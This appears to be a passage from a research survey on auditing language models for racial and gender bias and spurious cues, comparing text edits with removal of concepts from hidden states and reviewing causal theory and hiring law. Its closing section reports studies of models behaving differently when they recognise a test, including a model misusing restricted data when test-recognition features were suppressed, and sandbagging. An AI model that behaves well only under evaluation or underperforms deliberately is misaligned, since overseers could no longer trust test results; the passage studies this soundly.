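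These gaps may be smaller in the newest models. Ul Haq and colleagues found that demographic edits changed shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, and less in GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Affine editing

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias in four open models with affine editing, which moves every hidden state to a neutral point along a race direction and a gender direction. They found these directions using a separate dataset of short, invented decision scenarios. For each layer, the method works as follows:

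1. Average the hidden states over all tokens for each group, such as texts with White names and texts with Black names. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that number across hidden states, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: *b* = ½(*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*).
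4. When the model reads a CV, move the hidden state *h* of every token to that midpoint:

*h′* = *h* − Σ (*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The sum adds the corrections for race and gender.

Suppose the direction for race is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The White average along *u* is 3 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint *b* is 2. A hidden state of (5, 0) has a value of 3 along *u*. The edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.4, −0.8) and lowers the value to 2. Deleting the direction would give (3.2, −2.4) and lower the value to 0, which is outside the range between the group averages. In preliminary tests, deletion badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, and some could no longer give valid answers.

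Affine editing does not guarantee linear erasure. Because step 2 rescales the difference between the groups, *u* usually isn't parallel to the line between their averages. So the averages can still differ after the edit, and a linear probe may still detect race.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. Some individual gaps were larger, such as with one version where Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

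This method transferred to new prompts much better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace did. It was tested on larger models, and it edited every token and layer, which makes race harder to recover from the name in later layers.

### Did the colleges signal race?

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mainly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

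The table shows the results with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favors the historically Black colleges. The last two columns give the percentage of all applicants the model would interview.

| Model | Gap before edit | Gap after edit | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.3 | +0.3 | 82 | 81 |
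| Gemma-3 12B | +7.6 | −2.1 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +2.6 | +1.0 | 84 | 88 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +7.6 | −1.0 | 58 | 51 |

The text edits show that the college affected the decisions, but a college signals prestige, location and academic focus as well as race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they cannot definitively attribute the gap to race. Their main evidence that race played a part is that the gap shrank when they edited a race direction learned from other texts, in which names signaled race.

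Together, the two tests suggest that the college affects the decision by moving the hidden state along the same direction as a Black or White name does. Swapping colleges alone doesn't show which association matters, and editing the race direction alone would show only that the direction can affect decisions. The argument resembles mediation analysis, which holds a suspected intermediate step fixed and measures how much of the effect remains, in this case the effect of the text edit.

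The race direction might also encode income and education, because it was learned from names, which suggest both. Editing it could then also weaken the effect of a college's prestige. But a simple preference for prestige would probably favor Georgetown and Emory, whereas all four models favored Howard and Morehouse, just as they had favored Black names. Race is therefore the more plausible explanation, although the models could have favored these colleges for some other reason.

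A more serious problem is that the edit changed decisions in ways that correcting a racial gap cannot explain. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B originally chose to interview 46% of applicants from the mainly White colleges and 52% of those from the historically Black ones. After the edit, the rates were 74% and 73%. Removing only the effect of race would presumably have brought the two rates together near their original level. The edit may have made the model less sensitive to many details of the CV, including the college.

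A control with random directions would help to test this, but Karvonen and Marks report none. Another useful control would be to swap two mainly White colleges that differ in prestige. If the edit affects only race, it should leave the gap between those colleges unchanged. The auditor should also edit race and gender separately. The published edit changed both, and Morehouse is a men's college, so some of the change could come from gender.

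The evidence is strongest for Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, which started with large gaps. Each interview rate in this experiment comes from about 222 answers, so the original 2.3-point gap in Gemma-2 27B amounts to only about five answers.

### Written explanations did not mention race or gender

Karvonen and Marks searched models' explanations for biased decisions and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they looked more closely at the explanations for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns. In one case, the model accepted a CV from "Tamika Williams", with an explanation that described government IT skills as transferable, but rejected the same CV from "Todd Baker", partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

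Reading a model's explanations therefore cannot replace comparing its decisions. Asking a model to explain its decisions also does not reliably reduce the disparity between groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, when models compared applicants directly, asking for an explanation reduced the disparity in nine of 18 models and increased it in the other nine.

### When removal misses an effect of race

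In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) combined the tests on medical decisions. They wrote "African-American" or "white" into real patient notes, then asked Gemma-2 models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. For other cases, they asked whether to give pain medication. Changing the stated race significantly changed how likely the model was to answer "yes" rather than "no" in all five combinations of model and task.

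The search for race in the hidden states used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. One feature responded to mentions of Black identity, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. In the larger model, this feature alone distinguished notes about Black patients from notes about White patients with an AUROC of 0.72, even though only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

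Ahsan and Wallace set this feature and the others related to race to zero. This changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9% and slightly reduced the racial difference in two of the five cases. Removing the features at five layers at once did not help. Since the text edits had shown that race affected the answers, removal must have missed most of the information that mattered. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race was spread across many features or mixed with medical concepts.

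The same approach had worked on a simpler task, inventing patients with cocaine abuse. Of the patients the smaller model invented, 88% were Black, and setting the main race feature to zero reduced this to 46%. Success on a simple task therefore does not show that removal will work on a complicated one.

### When swapping names has no effect

The opposite also occurs, where a probe can detect an attribute but editing it changes nothing. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on a version of Llama 3.2 predicted the gender of the name at the end of a user's message better than chance, but changing the name had no effect on the model's output. Gender-associated ways of writing did affect the output, and the probes detected them almost perfectly. If erasing the name's gender from the hidden states changed this model's answers, the removal method would probably be damaging something else.

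Some researchers argue that such unused information is still a risk. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B, with only the applicant's name differing within each pair. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, so the similar approval rates were not the result of large opposite effects canceling out.

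They then added the average difference between the two groups' hidden states to the states for approved White applicants. At some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The reverse change had little effect on decisions about Black applicants, but in Qwen2.5 14B those decisions changed most.

These results show that the direction can change a decision, but not that names normally change it this way. To flip nearly all the approvals, the researchers multiplied the difference by 40. The original difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so the added vector was about 40%. Control differences between names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 changed the hidden state less.

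Fuentes and Mueller (2026) give a clearer example of why such steering is weak evidence that a model normally uses a concept. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, they found a direction that distinguished expert from novice users and subtracted it from Llama 3 8B's hidden states during the hiring task from Karvonen and Marks. The hiring rate fell from 95% to 41%, although the model's ordinary hiring decisions appeared to depend on other attributes.

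Tripathy and Buckmann's more persuasive evidence comes from changing the prompt. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. One successful prompt told the model to consider whether the applicant's name and region resembled those of past successful borrowers. With this prompt, the model approved 38% of new applications with White names and 10% of those with Black names. This is again a text-edit effect, because the model computed its hidden states from the text. A model with no measurable bias under one prompt can therefore have a large bias under another, especially one that tells it to consider the name.

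## Which test should an audit for discrimination rely on?

An employer who asks whether a hiring model discriminates could mean any of these questions:

1. Would the model have treated this applicant differently if her CV had signaled another race or gender?
2. Do outcomes differ between groups of real applicants?
3. Does the model infer race or gender from other details and act on it?
4. Will a repair still work with new jobs, prompts and applicants?

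An audit can use text edits to test how a model treats individuals, and removing a concept from hidden states can help show what the model infers. Comparing groups requires neither test. Checking a repair requires new text edits in settings that its developers did not use.

### Would the model have treated this applicant differently?

A local text edit is the best test for a discrimination audit because it compares CVs that applicants could submit. If Maria's CV gets 71 points and the same CV edited to be Martin's gets 74, the edited words lowered her score by three points, whatever happens inside the model. A removal effect of −2 does not measure a difference she could experience, since no applicant can submit a CV with altered hidden states.

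The text-editing test needs only the model's answers, so a regulator or an applicant's lawyer can run it. It also copies a design that economists have long used to test human employers, which makes the results easier to interpret. For example, Gao and colleagues could compare GPT-3.5-turbo directly with the employers in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment.

A text edit tests only the decision the auditor asks the model to make. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, CVs that differed only in names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay gap, which was less than 3 cents on the dollar overall.

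### Do outcomes differ between groups?

In the example with two recruiting channels, the model gives 80 points for ten years of experience and 60 for two, regardless of gender. Most of the men (80%) have ten years of experience, but only 20% of the women do. If the employer interviews everyone with 80 points, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview. Changing the gender in a CV would not reveal this disparity, because the score would stay the same. To find it, the auditor only needs to know which applicants were women and which applicants the employer interviewed.

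New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of comparison for automated hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each category of race and sex:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

For the women in the example, this is 20% / 80% = 0.25. If a tool gives scores, the rules published by American Legal Publishing use a scoring rate instead of the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. The median here is 70, so the ratio is again 0.25. Auditors must also compare combinations of race and sex, according to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*.

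A low ratio does not show what caused the gap. A ratio of 1 does not show equal treatment either, because a model could penalize women just enough to cancel their advantage in experience.

Missing data can also distort the ratio. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown, and auditors may exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data, according to a legal update from Seyfarth.

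Auditors cannot use name-swapped CVs in place of real applicants for this purpose, because they give each group the same qualifications and so remove the differences that may be producing the gap.

### Does the model infer race or gender and act on it?

Suppose the employer hides names. Maria's CV still mentions women's volleyball, and other applicants' CVs mention colleges, charities and neighborhoods. An auditor can edit any detail she thinks of, but she can't list every detail from which a model might infer gender.

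Removal can be done without a list of cues, because it starts from examples labeled by gender and finds what their hidden states have in common. If the model converts many different cues into one encoding of gender, altering that encoding should weaken the effect of all of them, including cues the auditor has never considered. The best evidence for this is the study by Karvonen and Marks, who learned a race direction from texts with names and found that editing it shrank a gap that came from colleges.

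The argument fails if the model encodes different cues in different ways. The subspace for race that Nguyen and Tan learned from names did not capture the effect of stating an applicant's race outright. Removal also requires labeled texts. Karvonen and Marks point out that earlier erasure methods mostly worked on a single vector summarizing a text. A current language model computes a vector for every token, and labels for individual tokens often don't exist.

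It is therefore best to combine the tests. The auditor first edits a cue, such as the college, and measures how much the score changes. She then removes or flips race in the hidden states and sees whether the effect of the college shrinks, using the checks described earlier to rule out general damage. Without the text edit, she would not know whether the cue matters to any decision. The second step requires access to the hidden states, so she needs either an openly available model or the developer's cooperation.

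### Will a repair hold in new settings?

Removing a concept from a model's hidden states can be a good way to reduce discrimination, but auditors still need to edit the text to show that the removal worked. Karvonen and Marks's change to the hidden states still worked when their prompts included realistic details, but Nguyen and Tan's made the model reject almost every applicant when the application's layout changed.

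The auditor should therefore repeat the text edits on the repaired model with employers, instructions and cues that its developers did not use. She should also check whom the model now accepts. Karvonen and Marks report that their edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8% in settings where the models had been unbiased. But in the college experiment, the edit made Gemma-3 12B accept many more applicants. A small racial gap does not show whether those additional applicants were qualified, which an employer would want to know.

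### Can race or gender be changed on its own?

Text edits and removal both seem to assume that race or gender can change while everything else about an applicant stays the same. Many statisticians doubt this because they think a cause must be something an experimenter could change, at least hypothetically. A person's race affects her schooling, work and speech from birth, so there is no otherwise identical person of another race to compare her with.

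Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. The subject of the experiment is then the employer, who sees an applicant as either Black or White. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, explains that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything that happened to the applicant before then is background.

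This approach suits language models well because the auditor can show both versions of a CV to the same model, and one run need not affect the next. A human recruiter would remember the first CV. The approach also requires every version of the treatment to have the same effect, but two names that both signal a Black applicant may affect the model differently.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that focusing on perception doesn't solve the main problem. She holds that race is a system of social meanings and practices, not a trait like freckles, so an employer who learns an applicant's race may read the rest of the CV differently. For example, segregation has left many Black neighborhoods in the United States with worse schools, so an employer may take the same high school diploma to mean less on a Black applicant's CV. Although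 the two applicants have the same credentials on paper, the employer sees them as differing in more than race.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) illustrates this with a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. People see a witch casting a spell when she has the hat and warts, and a woman waving a branch and talking to herself when she doesn't. The hat and warts change what people think she is doing, so the anthropologist hasn't varied whether she seems to be a witch while keeping the perceived action the same.

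A language model might similarly treat "rebuilt our reporting system" as a more technical achievement on Martin's CV than on Maria's. The result of a local edit includes this effect, which is appropriate if the auditor wants to know how the model treats the two applicants. She runs into difficulty if she tries to separate the effect of gender from that of perceived technical skill.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that separating race from the traits associated with it depends on moral judgments. If a Black name also suggests a lower income, a researcher can treat that association as part of perceiving race, or choose names that suggest equal incomes. The choice depends on which similarities she thinks entitle applicants to equal treatment. Removing race from hidden states requires the same judgment. An auditor who removes race but preserves income as a control concept has decided that a response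 to perceived income does not count as a response to race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a related objection to causal diagrams in an earlier paper, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* One example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. The rates were roughly equal within departments, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. In a standard diagram of this case, sex is a cause of both the choice of department and the admission decision, and researchers who use the diagram assume that they can change either link without affecting the other.

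Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it. They compare this to belief in the resurrection, which is part of Catholicism and not something Catholicism causes. If they are right, even a carefully propagated edit has a problem, because the equations for a male Maria depend on "male" keeping its meaning whatever the auditor changes about its links to education and work.

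In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) accept that race is socially constructed but think researchers can still study its parts, such as names, dialects and neighborhoods, some of which an experimenter can change. A researcher can vary a racial cue that someone else sees, or study how differences in one part affect people within the same group. Names can track race closely. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) note that about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black.

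An auditor who tests names and neighborhoods separately can make narrower and clearer claims, such as "the model gives lower scores to applicants with these surnames". Kohler-Hausmann objects that these elements of race may get their effects from being combined, so the separate results might not add up to the effect of race.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) may contain the most useful defense of name swaps. Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race rather than a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann had imagined a society in which commoners step off the sidewalk for royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Weinberger points out that lending a commoner the cape and stick is a good test of whether people treat royals differently, even though the commoner does not become a royal and royalty is more than a cape.

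People have to recognize the signal. Weinberger notes that Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among Black people but which survey respondents did not associate with them. An auditor should similarly check that the model associates her signals with the groups they are meant to indicate.

Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that counterfactuals alone don't define discrimination. In an example he discusses, an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, which suggests discrimination based on sex. A woman married to a woman would have lost hers too, which suggests discrimination based on sexual orientation instead. The experiment itself doesn't determine which comparison is right.

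The two sides disagree less about name-swap audits than this dispute suggests. Kohler-Hausmann considers such studies valuable evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade us because most people believe that applicants with those credentials should get the same response, not because the studies isolate the effect of race. The objection therefore does little to weaken the text-edit test of individual treatment, as long as the auditor reports the changes and explains why the two CVs deserve the same score. It is more serious for removing race from hidden states, which requires a boundary between information about race and everything else. Experiments can show whether a model's hidden states have a separable part that encodes race, but they can't determine which associations an auditor should count as race.

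### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known attempt to turn these comparisons into a standard is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where she belonged to a different demographic group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) compares two probabilities, which must be equal:

P(*ŷ*ₛ₊ | *s*⁻, *o*) = P(*ŷ*ₛ₋ | *s*⁻, *o*)

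Here *ŷ* is a favorable decision, *o* is what we know about the applicant, *s*⁻ is her actual group and *s*⁺ is the other group. The subscript on *ŷ* shows which group the intervention puts her in. For Maria, the right side is her actual probability of an interview, and the left side is the probability she would have if her gender were changed to male, given what we know about her as a woman.

To calculate the left side, an auditor has to decide what else would change along with gender. Kusner and colleagues recalculate everything that gender causes, which calls for a propagated edit. But *The Fairness Field Guide* describes their definition as changing the attribute with "all other attributes" equal, which sounds like a local edit. In the earlier example, being male would have given Maria a master's degree, so a model that scores only degrees treats her fairly by the local edit but not by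 the propagated edit.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Neither edit is a neutral choice, because an audit that uses the local edit does not fault the model for passing on disadvantages from school and earlier jobs, while one that uses the propagated edit does, even if the degree matters for the work.

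A compromise is to propagate only some effects. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes methods that trace the effects of race along different paths and allow only those that someone has judged fair. An auditor might keep Maria's degree but change a career break she took to care for children. The auditor would then have to defend that choice and the causal diagram behind it.

Auditors could avoid these choices if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity. An algorithm satisfies demographic parity when its decisions are equally favorable to each group on average. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm meets this standard, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that meets it counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*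 (2024) rejects the equivalence.

The example with two recruiting channels supports the rejection. Changing an applicant's gender changes neither her channel nor her experience, so a score based on experience is counterfactually fair. But men still score higher on average. Counterfactual fairness guarantees equal outcomes only if race or gender causes every relevant difference between the groups.

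### What do current laws require auditors to measure?

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Local text edits provide evidence about disparate treatment, and selection rates about disparate impact.

A text-edit effect does not by itself settle a claim of disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann pointed out in 2020 that under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, a plaintiff can succeed by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" even if other factors contributed. Constitutional claims against government bodies require more. Kohler-Hausmann explains that the decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Comparing Maria's score with Martin's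 does not show what the employer intended, because it measures only the model's behavior.

New York City's law has applied since July 2023. It requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The required calculations compare groups, so an employer can meet that requirement without swapping names or examining hidden states.

In December 2025, the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Cunningham and Witt report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that the comptroller found far more potential violations than the city did in the same sample of companies.

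Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it. The law also prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An auditor can change the zip code in each CV and check whether the model's scores change. If they do, the model uses the zip code, but she needs further evidence that it stands in for race and not, for example, the length of the commute. Employers must also tell employees that they use AI, but Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June 2026, the state had postponed the detailed rules.

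Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires disclosure rather than bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Courts are also hearing claims under older laws. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

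The table matches each audit question to a test. It lists the propagated edit separately because that edit is used to estimate what would have happened if the applicant had lived as a member of another group.

| Audit question | Test | Access needed | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the model treat this applicant differently if her CV signaled another race or gender? | Local text edits, with several names per group and repeated runs | The model's answers | The name signals something else, such as class, or the model does not recognize the signal |
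| Would she get a different result if she had lived as a member of another group? | Propagated text edits | The model's answers and a causal model of the applicant's life | The causal model is wrong, or people disagree about which effects to include |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Selection rates of real applicants, with no intervention | Decisions and applicants' race and gender | Readers mistake a gap for proof of unequal treatment, or data are missing |
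| Does the model infer race or gender from other details and act on it? | Text edits of those details, then removal or flipping in the hidden states | Hidden states and labeled texts | Removal damages other information or misses part of the encoding |
| Will a repair hold in new settings? | New text edits and group comparisons on the repaired model | The repaired model's answers, and real decisions for the group comparison | The test settings are too similar to those used to develop the repair |

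## Which test should an audit for spurious cues rely on?

Feder and colleagues describe a doctor who writes wordy notes and sees unusually many patients with severe depression. A model trained on these notes to detect depression could treat wordiness as a sign of the illness. It would then do well on this doctor's patients but badly on those of a colleague who writes briefly. Wordiness is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used.

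In a discrimination audit, a lower score for Maria than for Martin is itself harmful. In an audit for spurious cues, a model's response to writing style does no harm while style and diagnosis go together. It becomes harmful when the data change and they no longer do, so the audit has to predict errors on notes that the auditor may not have yet.

A text edit can supply part of that prediction. Style and diagnosis "agree" when a wordy note describes a depressed patient or a brief note describes someone who isn't depressed. Suppose the model classifies 95% of these notes correctly, but only 60% after the auditor rewrites them in the opposite style. If style and diagnosis agree in 90% of the first doctor's notes, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In a hospital where the two are unrelated, they agree half the time and accuracy should be 77.5%. If only 10% agree, it should be 63.5%.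 The calculation assumes that the rewritten notes resemble real ones and that nothing else differs between the hospitals.

Removal tests whether a model can still detect depression after a developer takes the encoding of style out of its hidden states. If accuracy rises on the second hospital's notes, the repair has worked there. If accuracy falls everywhere, the task may need some of the information in the style, or removal may have damaged correlated features.

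An auditor who already has correctly labeled notes from the second hospital should run the model on them. That is the most direct test of how well the model will do there, and it requires no intervention. She still needs text edits to find out which cue causes the errors.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea behind these edits into a formal requirement. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to a cue *Z* if

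*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*))

for all values *z* and *z′*. Here *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been if the cue had had the value *z*. The text-edit effect must therefore be zero for every text, so opposite effects can't cancel. With a protected attribute in place of the cue, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Checking the requirement directly means using edited texts, which are hard to write for a cue such as style. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out the pattern an invariant model must show in ordinary data. That pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

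In film reviews, the label causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their rating. The cue might be the genre. Changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" should not change the rating a model predicts. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews of romantic comedies are positive, but only 20 of 100 reviews of horror films are. A model that gets every rating right predicts "positive" for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Requiring equal rates would force it to make mistakes. Instead, the predictions should not depend on the genre among reviews with the same rating.

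With votes on whether a product review is helpful, the text instead influences the label, because readers vote after reading it. Let the cue be whether the review is positive. Suppose there are 100 reviews of books, all positive, and 100 of shoes, all negative, and that half of each group are detailed. Book buyers mark every review as helpful, while shoe buyers mark only the detailed ones. A model that uses only the level of detail predicts "helpful" for 50% of the positive reviews and 50% of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 50% of the positive ones and all of the negative ones. This model is invariant to the cue and meets the requirement of equal predictions overall, but it fails the requirement that suits film reviews, which is equal predictions among reviews with the same label.

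In symbols, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and *Y* is the label, the requirements are:

- *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *Y*, if the label causes the text.
- *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, if the text causes the label and a common cause, such as the type of product, links the cue to the label.

The first requirement also applies when the text causes the label but the link between the cue and the label comes from how someone selected the data, for instance by keeping only products with many reviews. The link must be purely spurious, meaning that once the cue is known, the parts of the text it influences add nothing to the prediction.

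A model can satisfy the right requirement and still fail the text-edit test, because the requirement concerns whole groups of texts. But training toward the right requirement helped in experiments. Veitch and colleagues took clothing reviews and changed "the" and "a" into made-up tokens that were correlated with the rating. They then trained BERT with a penalty for violating either the right requirement or the wrong one. Reversing the tokens changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with the right penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the wrong one, which also reduced accuracy. In a test with real cues, the wrong penalty made one model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

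The gains carried over to new data. In the training data for the helpfulness task, the cue and the label agreed 30% of the time. On data where they agreed 80% of the time, a model trained without a penalty did worse than guessing, while models trained with the right penalty were much more accurate. These models were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, because they no longer exploited the cue. The researchers also used the standard dataset in which contradictions tend to contain negation words. The label causes the text in this dataset, since annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label. The penalty that matches this causal direction greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The other penalty brought no improvement.

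This affects how to remove a cue from hidden states. LEACE equalizes averages across the whole dataset, which is a weaker form of the second requirement. That requirement is wrong for film ratings, because a linear score would have to give comedies and horror films the same average rating even if people like the comedies more. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to biographies and trained each probe on one profession at a time, which comes closer to the first requirement. That suits biographies, because a person's profession shapes what the biography describes.

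Veitch and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model for new data. These conditions include that only the spurious link between cue and label changes, while the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label stay the same. A model that isn't invariant might do better still. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. An invariant model can't use that extra detail, even if it would improve predictions everywhere.

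A model that relies on this detail would pass a test that only swaps adjectives, but fail one that uses the propagated edit *X*(*z*), which also changes the detail. That failure would be no reason to reject the model in an audit for spurious cues.

### Does forgetting a cue help on new data?

Feder and colleagues tested this with the classifiers they had used to compare removal with text edits. They trained these on the "aggressive" data, where the concept correlated strongly with the label, and tested them on balanced data. The table shows accuracy for three encoders: ordinary BERT, BERT after further training on the same texts, and BERT after adversarial forgetting of the concept.

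| Concept | Task | Ordinary BERT | Further training only | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Positive or negative review | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Adjectives | Positive or negative review | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Gender | Mood | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | Mood | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

Forgetting helped in every case, and most for topic. Further training without forgetting slightly reduced accuracy, so the additional exposure to the texts doesn't explain the gains.

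Each encoder had its own newly trained classifier, so these results show that forgetting is a useful repair, but they don't show what the first classifier used. The researchers' text edits provide that evidence for gender and race, showing that classifiers trained on the aggressive data relied more on both concepts. No such evidence exists for topic, which is hard to edit. Removal is therefore the more practical tool for a cue like topic, provided that the developer has balanced data on which to check the result.

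The size of the text-edit effect did not predict how much accuracy a repair would recover. In the aggressive data, editing adjectives changed the predictions about three times as much as editing gender, yet forgetting raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points in both cases. A change in a model's probabilities lowers accuracy only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Adjectives also carry real information about whether a review is positive, so forgetting them removes useful information along with the spurious cue. To rank cues by the damage they will do, an auditor should count the errors that edits cause, as in the doctor's notes example, rather than average the changes in probability.

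Removal can reveal more about the original model if the classifier stays fixed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession were perfectly correlated. Among the sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, they switched off those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at telling professors from nurses rose from about 62% to about 88% without retraining, and to about 93% with it. The gain without retraining is evidence that the features they switched off had caused some of the original classifier's errors.

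They chose the features by judgment, so they didn't need biographies of female professors or male nurses. This is useful when a cue and a label always coincide in the available data, but it works only if a person can recognize the features and those features contain most of what the model uses. The method has done less well in later work on harder tasks. On Ahsan and Wallace's patient notes, switching off features missed most of the effect of race.

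### Does a model behave well because it recognizes a test?

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations where it could do something harmful. The results are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. If it behaves well because it recognizes a test, "this is a test" is a spurious cue, present in the evaluation data but absent after release.

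Researchers study this concept both by changing what the prompt says about the situation and by suppressing or strengthening the internal representation that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It is easy to add a sentence to the prompt stating that the user is real, but much harder to remove every hint that the scenario is artificial, which is one reason to look inside the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one of the first detailed attempts by a laboratory at this kind of test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model less often mentioned being tested and, in some settings, misbehaved more. In one scenario, it normally refused to train a system on user data marked "do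 not use", but with the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy.

The rate of misbehavior never rose above that of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that these features can restrain misbehavior in such scenarios, but that the model's good results did not depend on them entirely. Anthropic also examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model gave to test prompts with the features unaltered, and found that the features' natural variation predicted misbehavior only weakly.

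It is also unclear whether the suppressed concept was "this is a test". A feature for fake or suspicious content could respond to fraud or anything else that calls for caution, and a less cautious model might misuse data whether or not it recognized a test. Anthropic notes that recognizing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, so the result can be explained without strategic deception.

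Other results are mixed. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), changing hidden states along directions found by linear probes had little effect on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Changing sparse-autoencoder features had moderate success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

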